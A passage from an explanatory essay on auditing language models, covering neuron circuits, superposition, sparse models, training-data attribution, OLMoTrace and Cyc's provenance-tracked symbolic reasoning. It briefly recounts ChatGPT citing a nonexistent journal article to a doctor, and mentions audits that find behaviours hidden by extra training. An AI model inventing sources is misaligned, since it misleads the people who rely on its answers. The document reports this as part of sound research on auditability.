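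Suppose the full model scores "are" 4 points above the alternative, and this gap falls to zero once every neuron is fixed. If the gap is 3.8 points with the circuit alone, the circuit's *faithfulness* is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If the gap is 0.2 points with the rest of the network but not the circuit, its *completeness* is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. On held-out test sentences, about 200 neurons came close to both, counting a neuron once for each word where it acted. Circuits made of autoencoder latents were no smaller. The test left attention running throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism.

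Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers used the wrong baseline. They looked at the axes of an MLP layer's summed output, which have no special role, instead of the activations aᵢ. Switching to the activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the neurons, using a method called RelP. It freezes the nonlinear steps at their values for the current input and estimates every neuron's effect on the answer in one backward pass. They used RelP only to pick candidates, and tested faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

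They then asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. As with asking which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the model could go through an intermediate step, Texas, or recall the answer, Austin, directly. Their program found 257 neurons with large effects. By hand, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Suppressing each group changed the top answer as its label implied, except for the "state" group, which left the answer unchanged. Across 50 similar questions, intervening on one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

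This is good evidence that the model reached Austin by way of Texas, the kind of step an auditor wants to see. It is weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the full explanation, because the researchers chose them for their readable descriptions and left out 234 others. Another reason for caution is that Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. This matters here because Arora and colleagues chose a separate strength for each group, from −4 to 4 times its original activation. But the Texas neurons, unlike Hewitt's vector, were not trained to produce particular effects when steered.

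### Rereading the early evidence

Many researchers first learned about superposition from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the image model InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires.

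Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, which had been almost unreadable, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons became easy to interpret. If the superposition hypothesis is right, smaller networks should mix more unrelated concepts in single neurons, so Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but they did not combine cars with dogs.

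These results need not contradict the toy experiments in which networks packed extra features into shared dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this compression happens in the running state, where it is needed much more, and not in the neurons. In Qwen3-32B, for example, about 1.6 million neurons read from and write to a state of 5,120 dimensions. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

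In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Most of the apparent mixtures seem to come from what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron extends from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

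The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the figure. If the sample is representative, the 2 to 4 per cent would be 65,000 to 130,000 poles in this one model. A patient reader can also find a link between almost any two subjects in hindsight, so a description is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do on text that the description's writer has not seen.

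### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. AI agents at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata also works, ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each neuron.

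A judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This comparison is easy, because a passage about Colorado differs from random text in many ways, and Heap and colleagues found that even randomised networks can score well on tests of labels. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, had a model simulate its activations token by token from the description, and put the simulated values back. For strong activations, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that any such repair could undo. They could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

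The descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters how much the weak ones contribute. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They call this effect modest, and it is smaller than the damage Bushnaq attributed to autoencoders, but it isn't negligible. In the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so training with a little over half the computing power would raise loss by about the same amount.

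All of this describes what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron contributes when it fires. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for John the Evangelist. It looks polysemantic by the usual test, because password software and scripture are unrelated. But its contribution is the same in both cases, and the automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

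They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change to each number in an earlier part of the network would change each number in a later part. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in text to get one fixed table for each layer. It can then turn a vector inside the model into a list of words the model is ready to use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) cautions that an active pattern doesn't mean the model will produce the word linked to it. The readings are also noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions corrupt the average, and built a version that mostly discards those positions.

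With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represented related concepts. If the location of the Eiffel Tower were spread over a hundred neurons concerning Paris, towers and France, for example, an auditor could still read it, but would have to examine all hundred neurons.

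### A smaller share of a larger number

The 92.2 per cent comes from only part of one model. In November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were *dense*, meaning that every token passes through all of their neurons. In all four dense families, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3, but the number needed rose because larger models have many more neurons.

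| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The post also recalculated the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they had also kept every neuron in another expert that all tokens pass through. Including that expert, they had kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12 per cent, which is still sparse.

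An auditor who spent one minute on each of Gemma's 286,000 neurons would need more than two years to check a single token. Arora and colleagues needed only 257 neurons for the question about Dallas because their circuit had to account only for the model's few most likely answers, whereas the loss depends on everything that goes into predicting the next word, including grammar, tone and the probability of every alternative. So a person can learn in an afternoon why the model answered Austin, but cannot personally confirm that nothing else in the computation mattered. Even the small circuits are harder to read than their neuron counts suggest. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80 per cent faithfulness on the grammar task, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

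Those connections can mislead even when the neurons at both ends are clear. In the triangle example, any two feature directions had a dot product of −0.5. A neuron that writes feature 1 and one that reads feature 2 therefore appear to have a link of −0.5, even if the network never uses them together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these links *interference weights* in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They also still regard neurons as polysemantic, so Anthropic's researchers disagree about this. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, reports that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet both of its requirements for a basic unit, which must explain the model's activity accurately and stay clear across different texts.

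The choice of test text matters especially for safety audits. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for results on nonsense, jailbreaks, strange tokens and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, because hidden behaviour is most likely to appear on unusual inputs. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. An auditor who relied on the label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time but would miss this second role, which is the kind of behaviour an audit is meant to find.

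Auditors can make the task smaller by looking only at what has changed. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a specially trained model with the same neuron in the model it came from. This helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had hidden. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though the neurons need no labels.

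### Models trained to be readable

Developers could also build networks with fewer connections. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in their sparsest models. Each neuron then connects to only a few others. To find the circuit for a task, they removed as many parts as they could while the model could still do the task.

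One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. At the end of the text, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal forward, which determines the closing mark. A person can follow every connection in this circuit. Researchers have not produced an explanation this complete for any ordinary model of useful size.

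Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times more. Even if a sparse model needed only 100 times the computing power, a company would probably keep its dense model, and an audit of a small sparse model doesn't cover the dense one that customers use. The OpenAI team had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones.

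Researchers also dispute whether the circuits are faithful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the case for readability to single weights, but also cites a critique, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The concern is reasonable, because a small set of parts may be able to do the task even if the complete model does not rely on them.

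### Tracing an answer to training documents

Neurons and circuits concern the steps of a computation. To find the sources of an answer, researchers use *training data attribution*, which looks for the training examples that led a model to produce it. The classical method, *influence functions*, estimates how the model would change if its developer had left one example out:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹g

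Here n is the number of training examples, and g is the gradient of the error on the example in question, which gives the direction and rate of that error's change with the weights. H is a table of how the gradient of the average error changes with the weights. Multiplying the formula's result by the gradient of the error on a test question gives the estimated effect on the model's answer.

The Eiffel Tower was 324 metres tall until 2022, when a new antenna raised it to 330. Suppose 300 web pages give its height, and 100 of them still give the old figure. A model with a single weight, trained to minimise half the squared error, will learn the average, 328 metres. For an old page, g is 328 − 324 = 4 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the page would raise the answer by 4/300 of a metre, or 1.33 centimetres. This is very close to the actual result of retraining without the page,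 which would raise the answer by 4/299 of a metre, or 1.34 centimetres.

It would also be nearly useless to an auditor. Each page has little effect, but together the 100 old pages lower the answer by two metres. A list of influences would give each old page a tiny score and could easily fail to show what they have in common. None of the 300 pages that influenced the answer gives the figure 328. A language model would more likely choose one of the two heights than average them, but it too learns common facts from many documents.

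The method is also hard to scale. For a model with 32 billion weights, H would have about 10²¹ entries, and the method also needs a gradient for every training example. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) calls influence functions intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens. Researchers have developed approximations that need less computation, including *TRAK* (2023), and test them on *fact tracing*, the task of finding the examples that cause a model to state a fact. The usual benchmark takes facts that a model gets right only after extra training on a set of abstracts, then checks whether an approximation retrieves the abstracts that express those facts. Whether an abstract expresses a fact is a convenient proxy for causation, but a model might have learned the fact from one abstract and not from another that states it equally well.

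OLMoTrace looks for matching words instead of using gradients. Liu and colleagues built it for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. A program can search the list like a dictionary, halving the range each time, so it needs only about 42 comparisons to locate a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions.

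For each answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the least common words, about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and the answer. The main steps take about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user can open a page that contains those words and often follow a link to the original website.

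*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a biography of the singer Celine Dion as an example. One matching passage gives Dion's date of birth. Another reads "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from the biography of almost any musician. The survey describes the process as a way to identify and attribute memorised content, but a match like the second is no sign that the model memorised anything about Dion. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, warning users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the output, evidence for it or citations.

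The method can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which someone had renamed the variables. It found that OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match and the true source no longer ranked first. Ordinary paraphrase should have the same effect. If a model learned where the Eiffel Tower is from "the iron tower in the French capital", the method won't find that page when the model writes "Paris". Outsiders can't use the method on most commercial models, because the developers keep the training data private.

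### What a neuron does and why a claim deserves belief

Suppose an auditor has all of these tools and asks a model who wrote the fourth Gospel. The model answers "John". The auditor finds the neuron that contributes "John", confirms its effect by switching it off, and traces the answer to thousands of training pages that mention the Gospel of John. The auditor now knows a good deal about how the model produced the answer. But the Gospel doesn't name its author. The attribution to the apostle John comes from second-century Christian tradition, and most modern scholars doubt it.

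The neuron makes the same contribution for the password-cracking tool, where "John" is certainly right because the developer chose the name. Other neurons may well represent the scholarly dispute, and many models will mention it if a user asks, but what the model has stored about the dispute also needs a source. To decide whether to believe the attribution, the auditor would have to know who first made it, how long after the Gospel was written, on what evidence, and who has challenged it since. Some training pages probably contain all of this, but next-word prediction doesn't require a model to keep a claim together with the grounds for it.

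## The case that explicit symbolic knowledge makes answers auditable

A symbolic store can keep a claim together with its grounds. For example, an editor who enters (Fourth Gospel, written_by, John) can cite Irenaeus, a bishop who made the attribution around AD 180. The editor can also enter the modern objections as separate statements with their own sources. If a system takes its answer from those statements, a user can see who made the claim, when, and who disputes it.

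In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that AI's answers should be auditable wherever errors could have serious consequences. Douglas Lenat founded the Cyc project in 1984 and led it for almost four decades. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic reasoning. Their paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need, starting with explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get more basic knowledge each time, until the answers reach first principles or facts that the system takes as given. Every fact and rule along the way should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus concede that people rarely hold one another to this standard, although people do expect it in science and in important decisions about health or money.

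As an example of the opposite, they describe a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited an article in a real medical journal, by people who had published there, but the article did not exist. The doctor discovered this only by searching for the article.

### A daughter's first step

Lenat and Marcus illustrate what repeated "why?" questions should produce with an example in which a person sees their daughter take her first step. They ask whether that person is smiling. Most people would say yes without noticing that they had reasoned. To reach the same answer, a symbolic system needs six general rules and a description of the situation in logical notation, including the condition that the girl had never walked before.

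| Question | Answer | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the parent smiling? | The parent is happy. | People smile when something makes them happy. |
| Why is the parent happy? | Someone the parent loves has just achieved something important. | Learning of such an achievement makes people happy. |
| How does the parent know about it? | The parent saw it happen. | People who see an event know who did what. |
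| Why is it important? | The girl had never walked before. | A first step is an important achievement. |
| Why does the parent love the girl? | She is the parent's daughter. | Daughters are children, and people love their children. |

The engine finds this argument by first assuming that the parent is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. "Daughters are children" and "people love their children" give "people love their daughters", which combines with the description to give "this parent loves this girl". After about half a dozen more steps, the engine reaches a contradiction and rejects the assumption. The list of steps is the explanation, and Cyc can turn each step into stilted but readable English by filling in templates.

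A user who then asks why people love their children will find no further reasons in the record. That rule comes from a Cyc employee, who wrote it and checked it by hand. An employee's judgement is enough to support a rule about parental love, but a rule about what makes a borrower reliable would need better grounds.

Explicit steps also give people something to test. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, Cyc received statistical links, many of them accidental, between patients' mutations and their diseases. It searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain ran from a mutation to a nearby gene, then to a protein and a chemical reaction, and about ten steps later to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that the patient should have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look up in the patient database. They would not have known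 to check this from the correlation alone.

*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* also compares giving a good explanation to answering a child's series of "why" questions, but it applies logic to a network that is already trained. A user writes a logical statement about the network's concepts, such as one requiring equal outcomes for people with equal risk, measures how far the network satisfies it, and retrains the network if the result is poor. This can reveal and correct unfair behaviour, but it doesn't provide sources for the answers, because the concepts still come from the network's training.

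### Calculating with sources

The inference engine in the Eiffel Tower example could check whether a conclusion still had support after each deletion. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) presents a general way to do this for databases. Every stored fact gets a tag. The program multiplies the tags of facts that are needed together for a result, and adds the products if it can reach that result in more than one way. The method tags only facts, but a store can treat a rule as another tagged input.

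For the Eiffel Tower, the tags are:

- a: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris
- b: Paris is in France
- r: the rule that location carries over from one place to the next
- c: the Eiffel Tower is in France, according to the tourist guide

The provenance of "the Eiffel Tower is in France" is then:

a·b·r + c

An auditor withdraws a fact by setting its tag to zero. If a is zero, the expression becomes 0·b·r + c, which equals c, so the guide alone still supports the conclusion. If c is also zero, the whole expression is zero and nothing supports the conclusion.

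The tags form a *commutative semiring*, which means they follow the usual laws of arithmetic but without subtraction or division. Green and colleagues proved that the tags must obey these laws for the standard ways of rearranging a database query to leave its tagged results unchanged. An engine can therefore join tables in whatever order is fastest without changing the resulting tags.

They also proved that a program can compute the expression once and answer different questions later by substituting different values for the tags.

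| Question | How to read the expression | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion stand without a? | (false and true and true) or true | Yes |
| How many derivations does it have? | 1·1·1 + 1 | 2 |
| How likely is it that at least one derivation is sound? | 1 − (1 − 0.95·0.99·1)(1 − 0.9) | 0.994 |

The last row assumes that a is 95 per cent reliable, b 99 per cent and c 90 per cent, that the rule is certain, and that errors are independent. The independence assumption most needs checking. Suppose the editor had also copied a from the tourist guide. Both facts should then carry the guide's tag, g, and the expression becomes g·b·r + g. An auditor who only counted the two derivations would be too confident in the conclusion. Setting g to zero removes both, so the conclusion has only one source, and its reliability is 0.9, the same as the guide's.

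A plain list of inputs would be less useful, because two results can have identical lists but different expressions. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results list the same two inputs, but one can be derived from the first input alone and the other from the second alone. If the first input proves unreliable, only the result that can be derived from the second still holds. In a 2007 talk, Green and colleagues named trust conditions and tracing deletions as intended uses, in a system where separate databases share data.

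The method has limits that matter for common-sense reasoning. If someone enters by mistake that France is in France, the location rule can use that statement any number of times, and the tower's location acquires infinitely many derivations. Green and colleagues deal with this by allowing infinite sums. The lack of subtraction is a more serious limit, because a new fact can add support but never remove it. The argument about the smiling parent depends on the girl never having walked before. If someone enters a video of her walking a week earlier, the argument fails even though nobody has withdrawn a fact. Products and sums of the facts already stored don't reveal this, so a system like Cyc has to track exceptions another way.

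### Five premises

The case for auditable answers needs more than the algebra. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Each stored statement has a known and reliable source.
2. Each symbol means what its label says.
3. The system derived its answer from those statements.
4. The formal query means the same as the user's question.
5. A person can follow the record.

If all of these claims are true, a person can trace an answer to its sources, check the steps and work out what would change it. Later sections test the claims.

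A record of the statements behind an answer is still useful when one of them is false, because an auditor can trace the mistake to it. More damage is done when the system produced its answer in some other way and attached the statements afterwards, because the record will then mislead auditors, especially those who study it carefully. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) makes a similar distinction. It counts a system as neurosymbolic only if symbols with defined meanings take a direct part in learning or inference, so a language model that merely retrieves text or calls a tool doesn't qualify.

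A purely symbolic engine meets the requirement about derivation by design, since it has no other way to produce an answer, but its design doesn't guarantee the other four. A person can easily follow the argument about the smiling parent, but Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, advertises arguments hundreds or even thousands of steps long. At a minute per step, a thousand-step argument would take almost 17 hours to read. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether people catch more mistakes with such a record.

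### Models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a related argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one, as LIME and SHAP do. A second model that matched the first perfectly would make the first unnecessary. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. Rudin concludes that developers should use a model that people can read in the first place.

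The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin's main counterexample is from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, takes more than 130 inputs and has a secret formula. On data from Florida, a program called CORELS learned a short list of rules that was about as accurate:

```
if age is 18 to 20 and sex is male, predict arrest
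else if age is 21 to 23 and there are 2 or 3 prior offences, predict arrest
else if there are more than 3 prior offences, predict arrest
else predict no arrest
```

With explicit rules, a defendant can see which line applied and challenge a wrong count of prior offences, while someone with a COMPAS score may never learn that one of the 130 inputs was mistyped.

Rudin's models would pass only part of the test that Lenat and Marcus set. A defendant who asks why the model predicted an arrest can be shown the rule that applied. But if the defendant then asks why more than three prior offences should predict an arrest, the only answer is statistics from the training data. The rules are readable and the model does use them, but no one asserted them and they have no source that a person could question.

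Rudin's evidence also comes mainly from tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. Nobody has built a comparably readable model that handles ordinary language as well as current chatbots. OpenAI's sparse models are the nearest attempt, but they need far more computing power than dense models of equal ability. Rudin's advice looks right for a bank that scores loan applications from a form. A hospital that wants a system to read doctors' notes would need another source of interpretable parts, and Lenat proposed writing them by hand.

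### What it took to write Cyc

Cyc was first estimated to need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work, according to *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a set of lecture slides from the University of Mannheim. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of hand-written assertions. *How much is a triple* (Paulheim, 2018) estimated the cost at $120 million, or $2 to $6 per statement. Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the total at $200 million for 30 million rules.

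At 2,000 working hours a year, 2,000 person-years is about ten minutes for each of the 25 million statements that Cycorp reports, which is quick considering the work involved. Cyc's staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In one sentence, someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. If "head" were replaced with "roof", they would know that "its" referred to the barn. An employee would write down the missing knowledge, generalise it as far as it stayed true (animals have heads), then add that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse.

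General rules saved much of this work. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million statements to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, the staff connected it to the standard biological classification and added a single rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent.

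Besides breadth, Lenat wanted Cyc to be able to represent anything that people can express in English, and triples are too simple for that. Cycorp's example is "Casey believes that Lara performed the patient examination", which contains one statement inside another. Cyc's language, CycL, can express this because it allows statements about statements. However, no known method reasons quickly over everything that such a language can express, so most symbolic systems use something simpler, such as a knowledge graph.

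Cyc's developers worked around this with special-purpose reasoners. They had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One balances chemical equations, and another solves quadratic equations. A third handles relations such as location. It works out all chains of links in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following dozens of links from city to state to country. The reasoner has to store the links as well as the results for an auditor to see how it reached an answer.

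A general theorem prover backed these up and could in principle attempt any problem. Lenat admits in a footnote that Cyc had called on it as a last resort more than a million times in a row, and that it had timed out every time. This had been happening for decades. Around 2013 the team quietly switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

This was a sensible practical decision, but it means Cyc may not find a conclusion even when its own statements imply it. An auditor can check every step in the record of how Cyc reached an answer. But if Cyc finds no argument against a loan or a treatment, the auditor can't infer that its knowledge contains none.

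Liu concludes that Cyc failed. The system was supposed to become able to learn by reading, but it never did. Liu found no results on public benchmarks, and found that the known commercial uses resembled ordinary database and expert-system work. Cycorp kept most of the system private and withdrew its free version, OpenCyc, in 2017. Cyc is therefore a strange model for auditing, because its answers come with complete records, but outsiders can't inspect the knowledge base those records refer to without Cycorp's permission.

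None of this shows that the records are faulty. Most audits concern a limited subject, and those take much less work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another Cleveland Clinic project, which let doctors type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation). The system was meant to give its reasons for selecting each patient. According to Lenat's figures, reported by Liu, the clinic's work took about 120,000 new assertions, roughly half a per cent of the store, and 95 per cent of the assertions that Cyc used in its answers were already in the store. Doctors also confirmed the system's reading of their request by choosing among suggested fragments. This takes more effort than talking to a chatbot, but it lets them catch a bad translation.

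### Rules that are usually true

Almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. For example, people generally love their children, but some don't. So although the logic that connects the steps is sound, Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc produces strong arguments rather than proofs. They acknowledge that a long chain of default rules can lead to an error.

If each rule in an argument holds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all six rules about the smiling parent hold is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. For a twenty-step argument, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, each rule would have to hold about 99.7 per cent of the time.

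The 36 per cent is the chance that the argument works, not the chance that the conclusion is true. Even if the argument fails, the parent may be smiling at a joke. A second, independent twenty-step argument raises the chance that at least one works to 59 per cent. Some steps, such as adding two numbers or looking up a fixed definition, add no uncertainty, so an auditor should count the default rules in an argument rather than all its steps. A written record makes this possible, whereas a chatbot's fluent paragraph may not show how many such rules it depends on.

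Cyc collects the arguments for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to choose between them, such as favoring the more specific argument, rather than multiplying probabilities. Suppose that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in Lenat and Marcus's example most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. (In reality, most people there speak Spanish.) Cyc uses the argument about Vitoria because it is more specific, and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. An auditor can see both arguments and the rule that decided between them, and can correct the false premise about Vitoria.

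This works well as long as Cyc finds the relevant exception. Cyc limits the time for each search, and if time runs out before it reaches the argument from Vitoria, the user gets "Spanish" with a flawless explanation. Lenat and Marcus suggest using language models as a check. A person might distrust a conclusion from Cyc if hardly any human text resembles it, and distrust a language model's claim if no logical argument supports it.

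### Letting language models write the statements

Lenat and Marcus answer the objection about cost by proposing that language models do much of the writing. They had asked GPT-3 to translate a question into CycL: did you touch a blue object located in the capital of France on 25 September 2022? The translation amazed Cyc's staff at first glance, but closer inspection showed that it had the date touching the blue object, used wrong names or the wrong kinds of argument for several relations, and omitted "you".

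GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models are far better at writing formal languages, but the types of mistake it made are still instructive. A simple program can reject a statement in which a date touches something, because dates can't touch things. It wouldn't flag a missing "you", because a query can be well formed without one. As models improve, the remaining mistakes are likely to be of this second type, which people will notice only if they compare the formal version with the original.

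Lenat and Marcus wanted Cyc to do some of the checking by trying to prove or disprove each draft statement from those already in its store. A contradiction may reveal a mistake in the draft or in the store, or show that two statements belong to different times or places. This check would miss a false statement that contradicts nothing in the store. Cyc could also already translate CycL into English, so it could produce English sentences with known correct translations, which its developers could use to correct the language model.

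*Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (Sowa, 2026) describes how John Sowa, a computer scientist who knew Lenat, has worked with Arun Majumdar since 2000 to derive knowledge automatically from existing sources instead of writing it by hand. Their current company has added language models to its methods. When a program takes a statement from a document, it can record the document as the source, so a user can check whether the document supports the statement. However, automatically built knowledge stores have errors of their own.

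Other researchers extract the statements from the language model itself. A talk announced in the International Center for Computational Logic's *News from Knowledge-aware AI* (2026) covered one such store, GPTKB, and a paper on whether this kind of extraction ever finishes and gives the same results when repeated. GPTKB version 1.5 contains about 100 million triples obtained by questioning GPT-4.1. It cost about $14,000, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per triple, compared with Paulheim's figure of $2 to $6 for Cyc. The triples are easy to search and help researchers study what the model has learned. They are no better as evidence than the model's answers, because an auditor checking "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can trace it only to GPT-4.1.

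Language models have therefore made statements easier to produce, but they haven't made it easier to provide reliable sources for them. Cyc's staff checked every statement by hand. If people spent one minute checking each of 25 million drafts, they would need about 208 person-years, a tenth of what Cyc took. A large organisation could manage that, but if the average check took ten minutes, the work would take about as long as Cyc did.

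### Cyc since 2023

Lenat died on 31 August 2023 (*He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Stanford Magazine, 2023), a month after the date on his paper with Marcus. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus did not expect anyone to use Cyc as a ready-made replacement for language models, but he held that Lenat's problem of getting machines to represent common sense and reason with it still needed a solution.

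Cycorp has continued with a narrower business, and in 2026 its website mainly advertised software for hospitals. *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI* lists products for recording charges, predicting what care patients will need after they leave, planning staff and dealing with insurers' refusals to pay. Cycorp claims more than 200 hospitals as users and offers continuous explanations that staff can trace to the patient's record. *Hospital Advisor* describes software that directs the movement of patients through a hospital, and compares it to an air traffic controller. These are a company's claims about its own products, and they don't show how much of Cyc's general knowledge the software uses.

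Hospital billing suits this kind of system because the rules are already written down, and a hospital that disputes an insurer's refusal to pay has to show which rule justifies the charge. But Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, revises its payment rules every year, and each revision makes some stored statements false until someone corrects them.

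## Whether one fact can be changed in the weights or in an outside store

When Medicare revises a payment rule, a hospital with a symbolic store can replace the outdated statement. A language model that learned the old rule from its training text has no separate statement to replace. Its developer can retrain it, which is slow and expensive, or try *knowledge editing*, which changes one fact in the model's output without full retraining. If editing worked well, the case for an outside store would be much weaker, because people could correct a network almost as easily as a database.

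Researchers often test editing with false facts, because a model can't have learned them beforehand. A typical test changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome.

### How ROME moves the Eiffel Tower

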